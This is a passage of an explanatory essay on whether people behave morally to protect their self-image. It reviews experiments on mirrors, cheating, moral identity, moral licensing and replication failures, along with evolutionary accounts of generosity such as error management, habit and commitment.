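If people behave well to protect their self-image, they should behave better when they are thinking about themselves. In an experiment by Falk (2021; also described by Bénabou and Henkel), participants could earn money by allowing another person to receive a painful but medically harmless electric shock. Some sat next to a mirror or a live video of themselves, while others sat next to a neutral video or nothing. Those who could see themselves were significantly less likely to take the money. A mirror shouldn't make people wonder who else is watching, though a live video might.

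In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues used mirrors to study what they called moral hypocrisy. Participants had to divide two tasks, one clearly more attractive, between themselves and a stranger, and could toss a coin in private to decide. Those who tossed it got the better task much more than half the time, so some must have ignored or reinterpreted the result. When participants sat facing a mirror, those who tossed the coin got the better task only about half the time.

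In Batson's experiment, the mirror seems to have made people keep to a standard of fairness they already accepted. Thinking about oneself could have this effect in more than one way. A participant might realize that cheating would make her a cheat, or the mirror might remind her of a rule she was about to break.

The economists Zvonimir Bašić and Eugenio Verrina approach the same problem by measuring people's standards. They distinguish a *personal norm*, what someone privately thinks is right, from a *social norm*, what that person believes others think is right. In their experiments, personal norms help predict behavior in dictator games and similar tasks even after allowing for social norms, so people aren't just doing what they expect others to approve of. This doesn't show that they are protecting a self-image, because people can do what they think is right without caring what it proves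 about them. They may also describe as right whatever they were already planning to do.

### When the expected effect doesn't appear

Two experiments looked for self-signalling and found no clear sign of it. Bénabou and Henkel report both.

Van der Weele and von Siemens (2020) gave participants a bracelet after they had decided how much to donate. Some would receive a bonus if they came back two weeks later with the bracelet intact, while others would receive it just for coming back. A person who expects a daily reminder of her decision has more reason to make a decision she will like remembering. But the two groups donated about equally.

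But a reminder doesn't always strengthen self-signalling. If the bracelet also reminded people how reluctant they had been to give, it would weaken their reason for giving, as the candid diary does in the honesty-box example. The bracelet should improve behaviour only among people who might otherwise forget a selfish act.

A second experiment by van der Weele and von Siemens suggests another reason why reminders may fail. Participants competed at push-ups and learned whether they had done well or badly. They later changed their views of how well push-ups measure fitness, and of how much fitness mattered to them, in whichever direction was more flattering. Someone who can reinterpret a bad result has less to fear from being reminded of it. This explanation is plausible, but if people can always reinterpret what they did, it is unclear why they would ever give up money to look good to themselves.

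Grossman (2015) varied whether a dictator's choice was certain to take effect or had only a one-in-three chance of doing so. This should make little difference to someone who cares about the recipient, because the average cost of giving and the average good it does both fall by two thirds. Someone protecting her self-image has more reason to give when the chance is lower, because she still knows that she chose to give but will usually keep the money.

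The effect could be large, as the honesty-box example shows. When there was a 30% chance of forgetting her motive, a selfish traveller never paid, because paying cost her 1.5 and could improve her self-image by at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If two thirds of payments came back out of the box, paying would cost her only 0.5 on average. Even if everyone else paid, so that a payment left her only 60% sure of her generosity, the gain in self-image would be 4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.72, which is more than 0.5, so every selfish traveller would pay.

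In Grossman's dictator game, people were only slightly more generous when their choices might not count, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is evidence against a strong self-signalling motive in that game, unless people give themselves less credit for a gift that may never happen.

The predicted effect does appear when a choice has no consequences. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2012) found that people offered more to protect endangered animals when the question was hypothetical than when they had to pay. There was no significant gap for a restaurant voucher, where the choice is little evidence of anyone's character. Bénabou and colleagues asked participants whether to redirect a donation from a place where it would save one person from tuberculosis to another where it would save three. About a quarter left the donation where it was, whether or not real lives were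 at stake. Participants' own money wasn't involved, so a hypothetical question didn't make the generous answer cheaper. But a hypothetical promise to protect animals can also impress a researcher without costing anything. Grossman's experiment reduced this problem by making the choices real some of the time.

Self-image may also matter less than social image where both are present. Bottan and colleagues (2025) asked a large sample of Americans to make hypothetical choices that revealed how much they would pay to feel richer than others and how much to look richer. They estimated that feeling richer was worth at most 19% as much as looking richer. Bénabou and Henkel think the design may have understated self-image and overstated social image, and the result may not carry over from wealth to morality.

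### Is it self-indulgent to care about one's own virtue?

If a student refuses to submit the abhorrent statement about the environment, she avoids saying something she finds repugnant, but a children's charity loses €15. A utilitarian might accuse her of *moral self-indulgence*, or caring more about her own virtue than about the children.

Bernard Williams discussed this accusation in a 1976 essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*, and agreed that it describes a real fault. A self-indulgent person focuses on and takes pleasure in her own generosity, instead of thinking about what somebody needs, as a generous person would. But Williams denied that everyone who refuses to do something terrible, even when it would lead to a better outcome, has this fault. A person may refuse because the act is terrible, without thinking about her own purity.

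The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even the most principled objections to harming some people to help a greater number are ultimately self-indulgent, because they put expressing one's values ahead of what happens to people. He asks why it should matter more that someone is used as a means than that several others die.

Frances Kamm, whom Chappell criticizes, offers a reply based on the victims. She holds that people have a status that makes it wrong to sacrifice them, and that they keep this status even if more of them die because others respect it. Chappell doubts that this would comfort the people who die. But even if he is right, someone who accepts Kamm's view has made a mistake about what matters for other people and isn't necessarily thinking about herself.

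That defence suits some refusals better than others. In another of Bénabou and colleagues' tasks, a participant could trigger the €15 donation only by deceiving someone, who would then miss out on €2. A participant who refused could say that she was being fair to that person. Submitting the statement about the environment deceived nobody, and the only loss to anyone was the €2 that another participant would otherwise have received. A student who refused to submit it can still say that she objects to endorsing something so bad, but it is harder for her to name anyone she was protecting.

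Caring about one's virtue doesn't always get in the way of caring about others. If the traveller at the fruit stall is too tired to feel much sympathy for the farmer, she may still pay because she would be ashamed not to, and the farmer is £2 better off. But suppose she learns that a thief empties the honesty box every evening and that the farmer lives nearby. If she cares about him, she has a reason to take the money to his door, whereas if she only wants to be someone who pays, she can still put it in the box.

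## Does seeing oneself as a good person lead to further good deeds?

People who say being moral is important to their identity behave somewhat better, on average, than people who care less about it. Researchers have had much less success improving behaviour by appealing to that identity, and several famous results have not held up. It is also unclear whether one good deed makes another more or less likely. A traveller who has just put £2 in an honesty box might pay at the next stall because she now thinks of herself as honest, or take something without paying because she feels she has already done enough.

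### Measuring moral identity

*Moral identity* is how central being moral is to a person's self-image. Most researchers measure it with a questionnaire that Aquino and Reed introduced in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (2002). It lists nine traits, including caring, fair, honest and kind. People picture someone who has these traits, then rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements about them.

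Some of Aquino and Reed's statements, such as "I strongly desire to have these characteristics," measure *internalization*, or how much a person wants the traits to be part of who she is. Others, such as "I often wear clothes that identify me as having these characteristics," measure *symbolization*, or how much she shows the traits to other people. Internalization is closer to self-image and symbolization to social image, but neither measures how honest or kind people believe they are. Someone can badly want to be honest while doubting that she is. Smith's wise man, who wanted to deserve praise whether or not he got it, would agree with the internalization statements.

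Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. If half of all people did some good deed, that would mean about 61% of those with a strong moral identity did it and 39% of those with a weak one. The correlation was about the same for helping others as for refraining from harm. But Hertz and Krettenauer concluded that moral identity predicts conduct no better than other psychological measures.

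Correlations were larger in the studies where participants rated their own moral identity and also reported their own good deeds. A person who likes to describe herself as good can give flattering answers to both sets of questions, whatever she does. She may believe her answers, since Carlson and colleagues found that people remember giving more than they gave. The questions also overlap. One symbolization statement is about taking part in activities that show others one has these traits. Someone who volunteers at a food bank will probably agree with it and then report that she volunteers, so part of the correlation comes from asking about the same behavior twice.

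A later meta-analysis, *Linking moral identity with moral emotions* (Lefebvre and Krettenauer, 2019), found a similar pattern for feelings. Moral identity correlated at 0.38 with the moral emotions people say they generally have, but at 0.24 with their emotions at a particular moment. The difference may arise because people describe both their character and their usual feelings flatteringly, though a question about usual feelings is also less sensitive to one bad day.

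Observing people's behaviour avoids relying on their flattering accounts of themselves, but it doesn't show whether a moral self-image causes good deeds. Volunteering may lead people to see themselves as moral, as self-perception theory predicts, or a kind upbringing may lead to both the volunteering and the self-image. Experiments that bring moral identity to mind and then measure behaviour deal with this problem better. Hertz and Krettenauer found the smallest effects in a group that included both such experiments and studies that measured identity indirectly.

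### Cheating within limits

In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that self-image limits how much people cheat. According to their *self-concept maintenance theory*, people want the money they can get by cheating but also want to keep seeing themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can without having to change that view.

That point depends on how easily a person can describe the act as something other than cheating. Taking a friend's pencil, for example, feels less like theft than taking 10 cents from his wallet to buy one. It also depends on whether she is thinking about her standards, because someone who isn't can cheat a little without noticing a conflict. In Mazar, Amir and Ariely's theory, small lapses don't count as evidence against a person, whereas in Bénabou and Tirole's model any lapse that a traveller remembers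 does.

They tested the theory with a puzzle. Participants had a few minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10, and earned money for each grid they solved. Some handed in their work, while others could destroy it and say how many they had solved. The second group claimed only a few more grids on average. In another experiment, people cheated about twice as much when they claimed tokens instead of cash, even though they exchanged the tokens for cash moments later, perhaps because claiming an extra token feels less like taking money. The students in Zurich who lied about their die rolls without claiming the full amount also fit the theory.

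If attention to standards matters, a moral reminder should reduce cheating. Mazar, Amir and Ariely asked some participants to recall the Ten Commandments before the puzzle and others to recall ten books they had read in high school. Among people who could cheat, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer grids on average, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations.

*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) reports 25 repetitions of this experiment, with 5,786 participants in total and a protocol fixed in advance. In the main analysis, which covered 19 of the repetitions, people who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 *more* grids than the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so even the largest reduction in that range was only about a sixteenth of the original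 effect.

This is strong evidence that the reminder doesn't work, but weaker evidence against the theory, because listing commandments might not make a student think about her own honesty. In that case, support for the idea that attention matters has to come from other research, such as the experiments in which Falk and Batson used mirrors. In the University of Amsterdam press release *Do moral reminders really reduce cheating* (2018), the replication team called the theory "very appealing" but wanted more replications of the findings behind it.

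A signature seemed like a more practical reminder. People usually sign a form at the end, after they have decided whether to lie on it. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Mazar, Ariely and two colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top. They ran two laboratory experiments and a field study with a car insurer. In the field study, customers who signed first supposedly reported driving about 10% more miles, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums.

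In 2020, the same team and two more colleagues published six new experiments, including a large direct replication, and found no benefit from signing first. The next year, the researchers who write the blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data were fabricated. The mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped, whereas real drivers' mileages bunch around typical values. The journal retracted the original paper that year, and in 2023 the same researchers reported signs of tampering in one of its laboratory experiments. No good evidence remains that signing first makes people more honest.

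### "Be a voter" and "don't be a cheater"

Another way to appeal to identity is to use a noun instead of a verb. Nouns like "voter" and "cheater" make voting or cheating sound like part of a person's character rather than something they did once. In a 2011 study, Christopher Bryan and colleagues asked people shortly before an election how important it was to them either "to vote" or "to be a voter", then checked public records of who had voted. In two experiments, turnout was 11 and 14 percentage points higher among people who had read the noun.

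Those experiments involved only about 300 people in total. Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the test in 2016 with several thousand people before primary elections in three American states, and estimated that the noun and verb wordings had approximately the same effect on turnout. Both wordings also increased turnout less than a short, ordinary message urging people to vote.

Bryan and colleagues replied that primaries are low-profile contests, in which few people may care about being a voter. Gerber and two colleagues then designed a second large field experiment to meet such objections, and in 2018 they again reported no effect. In 2019, Bryan and two others argued that different but reasonable analyses of the replicators' data do show an effect. The noun may help in some elections, but it isn't a dependable way to get people to vote if a difference of more than 10 points can disappear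 with a change of election or statistical method.

Bryan, Gabrielle Adams and Benoît Monin reported a similar result for cheating in 2013. Participants could earn money by misreporting something only they knew, such as the results of their own coin tosses. Those who read "please don't cheat" claimed more money than honest reporting would have produced, while those who read "please don't be a cheater" claimed little or no extra.

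The failure of the voting experiments is a reason to be cautious about this result too, although the cases differ. Someone who doesn't vote can tell herself that she is still a voter who was busy that day, whereas someone who lies about a coin toss has fewer excuses. Even if the wording works, it may not work through self-image, because participants also learn from "Don't be a cheater" what the researcher will think of people who cheat.

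### Why a good deed could lead to another, or to a lapse

Experiments using the same writing exercise have produced conflicting results. Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) found that people who wrote about themselves using words such as "fair" and "generous" then gave less to charity than a control group. Aquino and colleagues used the exercise in the same year and found that it made people more helpful. Irene Blanken and colleagues repeated Sachdeva's experiment in 2014 and found no effect.

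Psychologists use the term *moral licensing* for behaving worse after a good deed because the deed seems to have earned some leeway. They call it *consistency* when one good deed leads to another. In *moral cleansing*, the reverse of licensing, people behave better after a bad deed to repair their self-image.

Self-signalling can produce all of these patterns, as the honesty-box example shows. At a price of £4, which left a generous traveller 1 worse off, she paid if she would otherwise be 60% sure of her generosity, but not if she would be 80% sure. Licensing occurs if a good deed yesterday raised her confidence from 60% to 80%, so that she keeps her money today. Cleansing occurs if a bad deed yesterday lowered her confidence from 60% to 40%. The self-image she gains by paying then rises from 1.28 to 1.92, so she has more reason to pay.

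But yesterday's good deed may also make her care more about being generous, because she now has a record to protect. If the value she puts on her self-image rises from 4 to more than 6.25, she will pay even when she is 80% sure, and so act consistently. A bad deed could make her give up on being generous. If it cut that value by about half, she would stop paying.

The model allows either outcome, so predictions need an assumption about when each effect is stronger. In a 2016 review, *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, Elizabeth Mullen and Benoît Monin conclude that people tend to be consistent when they connect what they did with their values, and to license themselves when they think concretely about what they accomplished. A traveller who thinks "I'm an honest person" should pay again, while one who thinks "I've already given £2 today" should be more likely to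 take the next bag for free.

Mullen and Monin also found that many studies had no neutral group and only compared people who recalled a good deed with people who recalled a bad one. If the first group then gives less to charity, the good deed may have licensed selfishness, or the bad deed may have led the second group to give more to make amends. Hardly any study had shown significant consistency under one condition and significant licensing under another, though one would expect such results if researchers knew what switches people between the two.

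*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) tested four psychological theories by checking whether licensing and consistency appeared in the kinds of study where each theory predicts them. Two of the theories explain licensing. According to the *moral credits* theory, a good deed raises a person's moral self-image above the level she is comfortable with, so she can let it drop. According to the *moral credentials* theory, a good deed changes how the next act looks. For example, a manager who has just hired a woman can turn down another woman without appearing sexist to himself or to others.

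| Theory | What it predicts | Average effect in Ferguson and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| Moral credits | Licensing, unless the second act is plainly wrong and in the same area of life as the good deed, which would look hypocritical | No effect where the theory expects licensing, but licensing of 0.25 where it expects none |
| Moral credentials | Licensing when the second act is open to interpretation and in the same area as the first | Consistency of 0.16 |
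| Self-perception | Consistency when the first deed took real effort and the second is in the same area | Consistency of 0.16 after real deeds, but no reliable difference after allowing for how else the studies differed |
| Salience of moral identity | Consistency when people think about their values, licensing when they think about the deed | No reliable effect in either case |

None of the theories was well supported. But the test of the first two was rough, because Ferguson and colleagues treated any failure to do good as open to interpretation and any harmful act as plainly wrong. When they judged harmful acts one by one, they found no reliable effect under either theory's conditions. That left only five results for testing whether hypocrisy prevents licensing, which is too few to tell.

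### How large are the effects?

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015), the first meta-analysis of licensing, covered 91 studies with 7,397 participants and reported an average effect of 0.31. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals were more likely to publish positive results.

Two methods can correct for publication bias. Small studies reach significance only if they find a large effect, so if journals favour significant results, the small studies they publish will show larger effects than the big ones. One method uses this trend to estimate what an extremely large study would find. The other estimates how many non-significant results are missing and adjusts the average for them. Kuper and Bott (2019) applied both methods in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, and the estimated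 licensing effect fell to −0.05 with the first and 0.18 with the second.

Ferguson and colleagues point out another source of bias. The early meta-analyses left out studies whose authors hadn't predicted licensing, even if those studies tested it equally well. With such studies included, the average over 217 results and 31,242 participants was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reliable effects appeared only in particular kinds of study:

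| Effect | Kind of study | Results | Average | Corrected by study size | Corrected for missing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A good deed, then a chance to do something bad | 67 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Consistency | A small request for help, then a larger one | 37 | 0.44 | No clear sign of bias | 0.47 |
| Cleansing | A bad deed, then a chance to do good | 113 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

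After correction, neither the licensing effect nor the cleansing effect differs reliably from zero. Ferguson and colleagues warn that both methods can overcorrect when studies are small and their results vary widely, as is the case here. They treat their uncorrected averages as upper limits.

The evidence for consistency is stronger, but it comes from a special situation. In *foot-in-the-door* studies, somebody asks for a small favour, such as wearing a charity's badge, and later someone asks for a bigger one. People who agreed to the first request are more likely to agree to the second. They may have come to see themselves as helpful, but they may also find it awkward to refuse after saying yes. In other studies where people had a chance to do good after a good deed, the average effect of the first deed was close to zero.

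In a conference talk, *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) described repeating a random sample of the original experiments. Students in a doctoral seminar reran them online, with two and a half times as many participants and preregistered analyses. Of the 25 original findings, 73% had shown licensing. In the replications, 8% did (two results, one of them only marginally significant), 20% showed consistency, and 72% showed neither.

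The low success rate isn't surprising, because the original studies were so small. If the effects are only as large as the replications suggest, the typical original study had about an 11% chance of detecting one. Monin and Dale Miller's 2001 experiment, which started the field, found that people who had rejected openly prejudiced statements were then more willing to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision. Other researchers have successfully repeated it, but even here the effect size fell from 0.87 in the original to 0.15 in a replication at many sites with over 3,000 participants.

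These results are compatible with self-signalling, because licensing in some people and consistency in others could cancel out. The true effects in Ferguson and colleagues' data seem to vary considerably between studies. But an average near zero doesn't support the theory until researchers can predict who will respond in which way.

### Is licensing about self-image or reputation?

A good deed may license a later lapse because the person feels she has proved to herself that she is good, as many psychologists have assumed, or because she feels she has proved it to others. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared these explanations in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Licensing should be much stronger when others are watching if it depends on reputation, but about equally strong either way if it protects self-image.

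Moral licensing was stronger when participants gave their answers directly to an experimenter or knew that someone would see them. The average effect was 0.65 in these cases, compared with 0.13 when participants were alone. After a correction for publication bias, the estimates were 0.51 with an audience and almost exactly zero without one. This may also explain why Donnelly and colleagues found so little licensing, since all their participants took part online.

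The result is also the opposite of what self-signalling predicts. A good deed done in front of others is weaker evidence of good character because the person may have done it for show, so it should do less to license a later lapse.

However, the estimate for observed participants rests on only 11 results and 546 people, and the corrected figure could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and 0.79. The comparison is also between different experiments, not between people randomly assigned to be watched or left alone. Rotella and colleagues consider the evidence about self-image inconclusive because the experiments with little or no observation weren't designed to test it directly. They also speculate that people may not automatically think about what a good deed implies about them.

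A reputation for goodness should earn leeway only from people who know about the good deed. Monin and Miller found licensing even with a new audience, but their experiment was too small to settle the question. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable licensing, either in studies that presented the two tasks as having separate audiences or in studies that didn't. Individual experiments have also produced conflicting results. Kirk Kristofferson and colleagues (2014) found licensing only when the good deed was public, while Greene and Low (2014) found it only when people imagined a second act that would remain private.

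Hong, Tirole and Zhang (2025) report that public generosity was followed by less private giving, which fits self-image better than reputation. Suppose a traveller's neighbours have just applauded her for a donation, and she then stops at an unattended stall where they can't see what she pays. If she cared only about reputation, the applause shouldn't change how much she pays there. It might if it had satisfied her wish to think well of herself. But people may also have a rough limit on how much they are willing to give away, and someone who has reached it in public will give less in private even if she never considers her self-image.

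### Making up for bad deeds

In Ferguson and colleagues' second meta-analysis, which covered 132 results and 14,443 participants, people on average did more good after a bad deed than after a neutral one. The effect appeared when participants had a chance to do something good, such as giving to charity, but not when they were tested on whether they would avoid doing something else wrong. This may be because people feel that not cheating again does too little to repair their self-image, but Ferguson and colleagues note that nobody had predicted the difference.

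Harmful acts and failures to help led to almost the same amount of cleansing, 0.25 and 0.27, even though people generally judge harmful acts more severely. This also contradicts the prediction that people who do good to repair their self-image will do more of it after doing something worse.

Some of the evidence also has a simpler explanation. In *door-in-the-face* studies, someone makes a large request, which most people refuse, and then a smaller one, which many accept. Researchers can count the refusal as a bad deed and the later agreement as cleansing. But people may agree to the smaller request because the requester seems to have made a concession and it is polite to make one in return.

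Guilt is harder to separate from self-image. Suppose the traveller took some plums without paying last week and leaves £4 today. She may want to think of herself as honest again, or she may feel that she owes the farmer £2. Only the first motive would lead her to leave extra money at a stranger's stall or give it to a children's charity. In Ferguson and colleagues' data, the uncorrected effect was at least as large when the good deed was unrelated to the offence (0.30) as when it was in the same area (0.22). That counts against the idea that people are mainly making amends to those they wronged, but guilt could still explain the result, because a guilty person may feel better after helping anyone.

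## Why would evolution produce care for one's conduct where reputation is not at stake?

A good reputation brings allies, trade and help in hard times, so natural selection would favour people who behave well in front of others. It is harder to explain why it would favour the traveller who pays at an empty fruit stall, because she would seem to do better by paying only when somebody can see her and otherwise keeping her £2. Researchers have offered four main explanations, based on the danger of wrongly thinking one is alone, habit, the value of being trusted, and self-deception.

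These are explanations of how a motive arose, and what the person now wants may be quite different. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, draw the distinction with food, among other examples. People evolved a taste for rich food because calories were scarce, but someone who reaches for a slice of cake isn't preparing for a famine, and she may still want it after a large dinner. A wish to be honest could likewise have evolved because honest people had better reputations, even if the traveller never thinks about hers. (Byrnes's Approval Reward is one proposal for how the brain might produce such a wish.)

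### The cost of wrongly thinking one is alone

People who think that nobody will find out are sometimes wrong. Suppose that whenever the traveller feels sure she is alone, there is a 3% chance that a neighbour can see her. Paying costs her £2, but if a neighbour sees her leave without paying, she loses future favours worth £200. Over 100 such visits to stalls like this, always paying costs her £200. If she never pays, a neighbour sees her three times on average, and she loses £600. She therefore does better to pay every time, even though she is nearly always right that nobody is watching. Not paying is better only if the chance of being seen is below 1%, which is £2 divided by £200.

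In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated a similar problem, in which agents do not know whether they will meet the same partner again. Each generation of 500 agents paired off to play a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player can sacrifice something to provide the other with a larger benefit. Some pairs played once and others played many rounds. Each agent received a cue about which kind of game it was in, but the cue could be wrong. The agent then either never cooperated or played *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and afterwards copying the partner's last move. Agents that earned more left more offspring, and each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

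In one set of simulations, agents interpreted their cues as accurately as possible, while their rate of cooperation in games they believed to be one-off evolved from near zero. In a typical case, half of all games were one-off, each benefit was worth three times what it took to provide, and an agent that believed a game was one-off had a 16% chance of being wrong. Agents evolved to cooperate in 87% of the games they believed to be one-off when repeated games lasted five rounds on average, and in 96% when they lasted ten.

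The payoffs explain why. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, and cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3. An agent that defects gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. An agent that cooperates gets 2 in every round, which comes to 2 in a one-off game and 10 over five rounds. Cooperation therefore loses 1 if the game is one-off and gains 7 if it is repeated. With a 16% chance of repetition, the average gain is 0.16 × 7 − 0.84 × 1 = 0.28. (Against a partner who always defects, cooperation simply loses 1, so it pays only when enough others cooperate.)

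In another set of simulations, the agents always acted on their beliefs, and they evolved to need very little evidence before treating a game as repeated. With the same costs and benefits, they cooperated in about 60% of the games that were actually one-off and defected in only 1% of the repeated ones.

The two sets of simulations correspond to two different people at the stall. One traveller keeps feeling that somebody may be behind the hedge, so she pays out of caution. The other is sure that she is alone and pays anyway. Only the second would still pay if secrecy were guaranteed. Delton and colleagues suspect that selection has shaped both beliefs and motives. They expect the same reasoning to apply to judgements about being observed, but they didn't simulate that case.

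Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, point out that the agents behave as an unbiased, rational agent would. The calculation above shows the same thing, since anyone who understood the odds would cooperate. So the model explains why generosity can benefit the giver, but not why people would come to value it instead of working out the odds each time. If the odds change because a double-blind procedure convinces people that nobody can find out, someone who calculates should stop giving, while someone who inherited a wish to give, suited to the odds her ancestors faced, might continue.

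Critics have mainly objected that the agents had too few options. An agent that defected in the first round had to keep defecting. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, point out another possible strategy, which is to defect at first and start cooperating once the game turns out to be repeated. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, reran the simulations with agents that could do this, and cooperation in one-off games became less common. He then made these agents more selective about whom they kept cooperating with, and added a few agents that forgave a single defection. Cooperation in one-off games practically disappeared under all 750 combinations of settings that Delton and colleagues had used.

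Zefferman also analysed the case where agents have no cue at all, which should favour cooperation most. Cooperating in the first round was stable in 237 of 250 combinations with the original strategies, in 160 when defectors could repent, and in none with the final mix.

The error-cost explanation works only if neighbours hold grudges, because forgiveness would also change the traveller's calculation. If a neighbour who catches her will accept an apology and £20, never paying costs her only about £60 over 100 visits, compared with £200 for always paying.

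Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, reply that Zefferman's result agrees with their model. In his final mix, an agent does best to defect first even if it is certain that the relationship will be long. It then loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one, so their model also predicts defection. The reply is fair, but the explanation still depends on the assumption that agents do better by cooperating from the start in long relationships. Delton and Krasnow consider this assumption safe because their main opponents also accept that humans evolved to reciprocate.

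The assumption that repeated dealings alone can sustain cooperation now looks less safe. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) modelled games in which players choose how much to transfer to each other. Repeated dealings sustained cooperation only if the model excluded players who give more to a stingy partner and less to a generous one. Such players don't last, but they open the way for others who give less and less. Cooperation held up reliably only when groups also competed with one another. Players then evolved to cooperate with their own group but not with outsiders, which is how participants in Papua New Guinea behaved in a one-off game.

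All these models leave out gossip. A traveller seen stealing may be able to make peace with the farmer, but she will find it harder to make peace with everyone who has heard the story. Delton and colleagues argue that adding reputation among third parties would strengthen their results. This is plausible, and such a model would fit the fruit stall best, but it needs its own simulations.

Experiments with real people offer the explanation little support. Akdeniz and van Veelen observe that people distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and games that aren't, which fits poorly with a theory that says the distinction is too risky to make. Delton and colleagues cite the eye-image experiments as a sign that people respond to cues of an audience whatever they say they believe, but that effect has mostly disappeared in later experiments. Raihani and Bshary (2012),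 in *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, found that people who saw eyes during an online dictator game gave no more than a control group and less than people who saw flowers.

### Habits formed in company

The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues look for the answer in what people learn during their lives. According to their *social heuristics hypothesis*, people mostly deal with others whom they will meet again. Cooperation usually benefits them in those dealings, so it becomes a habit. They then cooperate in anonymous encounters too, unless they stop to consider that it won't benefit them there. On this account, evolution only had to make people good at forming habits. The traveller who pays from habit is doing what she always does at a shop, rather than protecting her reputation or her self-image.

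Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand tested the spillover directly in 2016. Some participants played long repeated games in which cooperation paid, while others played very short ones in which it didn't. Everyone then played several one-off games with strangers. Those who had got used to cooperating were more generous, mainly if they tended to rely on intuition. This is good evidence that a habit can carry over from one game to the next within a single session, though the hypothesis is about habits that take years to form.

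A better-known test used time pressure. In 2012, Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait. This is what one would expect if cooperation is a habit and selfishness takes thought. Five years later, 21 laboratories published a joint replication. Among participants who kept to the time limits, hurried people contributed about 10 percentage points more, as in the original study. But two thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline, and with everyone included, the difference was −0.4 points. The original result probably arose because people who can decide quickly differ from people who can't.

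Meta-analyses have also disagreed. Rand's 2016 analysis found 17% more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition in games where cooperating brought no future benefit. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments and found a smaller effect that depended entirely on six experiments that told people to follow their emotions. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports more selfish reactions under extreme time pressure. It also questions the assumption that old habits apply to new situations without effort, since a person must first notice that an anonymous game resembles her everyday dealings.

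These failures count against the idea that people are generous when they don't think. They are weaker evidence against spillover, because a person could rely on a familiar rule even after thinking about it. But habit alone is a poor explanation for people who evidently considered their options, such as the Zurich students who claimed 4 francs when they could have claimed 5. Habit may still contribute to self-image. If Bem was right that people learn about themselves by noticing what they do, a traveller who always pays from habit will come to see herself as honest and may then want to live up to that.

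Zefferman prefers a related explanation, that people evolved to learn the norms of whatever group they grow up in. He points out that generosity in experiments varies a great deal between societies. A society's reliance on markets and the gains its members can make by cooperating predict that variation better than individual characteristics do. Zefferman's explanation can account for why the traveller feels she should pay for plums and someone else feels he should share his meat. It is weaker at explaining why she obeys the norm when she is alone, because a good learner could also learn that people only need to obey it in public.

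### Being the kind of person others can trust

Suppose the farmer wants to hire someone to run the stall, and she can't check the takings. Both would gain if the helper were honest. A selfish applicant would steal, and the farmer knows this, so she won't hire him. She could hire an applicant who would feel too guilty to steal. His conscience costs him money every time he could have stolen, but without it he would have had no wages.

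The economist Robert Frank made this argument in a 1987 article and his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*. He saw moral emotions as a way to commit oneself to behaviour that will not be in one's interest when the time comes. Akdeniz and van Veelen, who think researchers have neglected the idea, stress that it doesn't require the two people to be related or to meet again. The idea also explains less attractive emotions, such as anger. A person who angrily rejects an unfair share of some money leaves both sides with nothing, but people who expect such anger will offer him more.

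The helper's conscience is useful to him only if the farmer can recognise it. A thief who could imitate it perfectly would get the job and then steal the takings. Frank argued that emotions show in faces and voices in ways that are hard to fake. In an experiment he published with two colleagues in 1993, strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance whether the other would defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Frank still expected some cheats to survive, since people stop checking carefully when nearly everyone is honest.

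A conscience might still give way to a large enough temptation. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak (2015) used a model called the *envelope game* to explain why people put more trust in someone who doesn't even consider what he could gain by cheating:

- A sealed envelope contains the amount that player 1 could gain by defecting in this round. It is usually small but occasionally large.
- Player 1 decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate.
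- Player 2 sees both decisions and either ends the relationship or lets it continue. If she lets it continue, there is another round with probability w.

In the stall example, the locked cash box corresponds to the envelope. Say the helper earns £10 a week and has a 90% chance of keeping the job for another week as long as the farmer wants him. An honest helper can then expect to earn £10 / (1 − 0.9) = £100 in total. The box holds £40 in nine weeks out of ten and £300 in the other, when the village has a fair.

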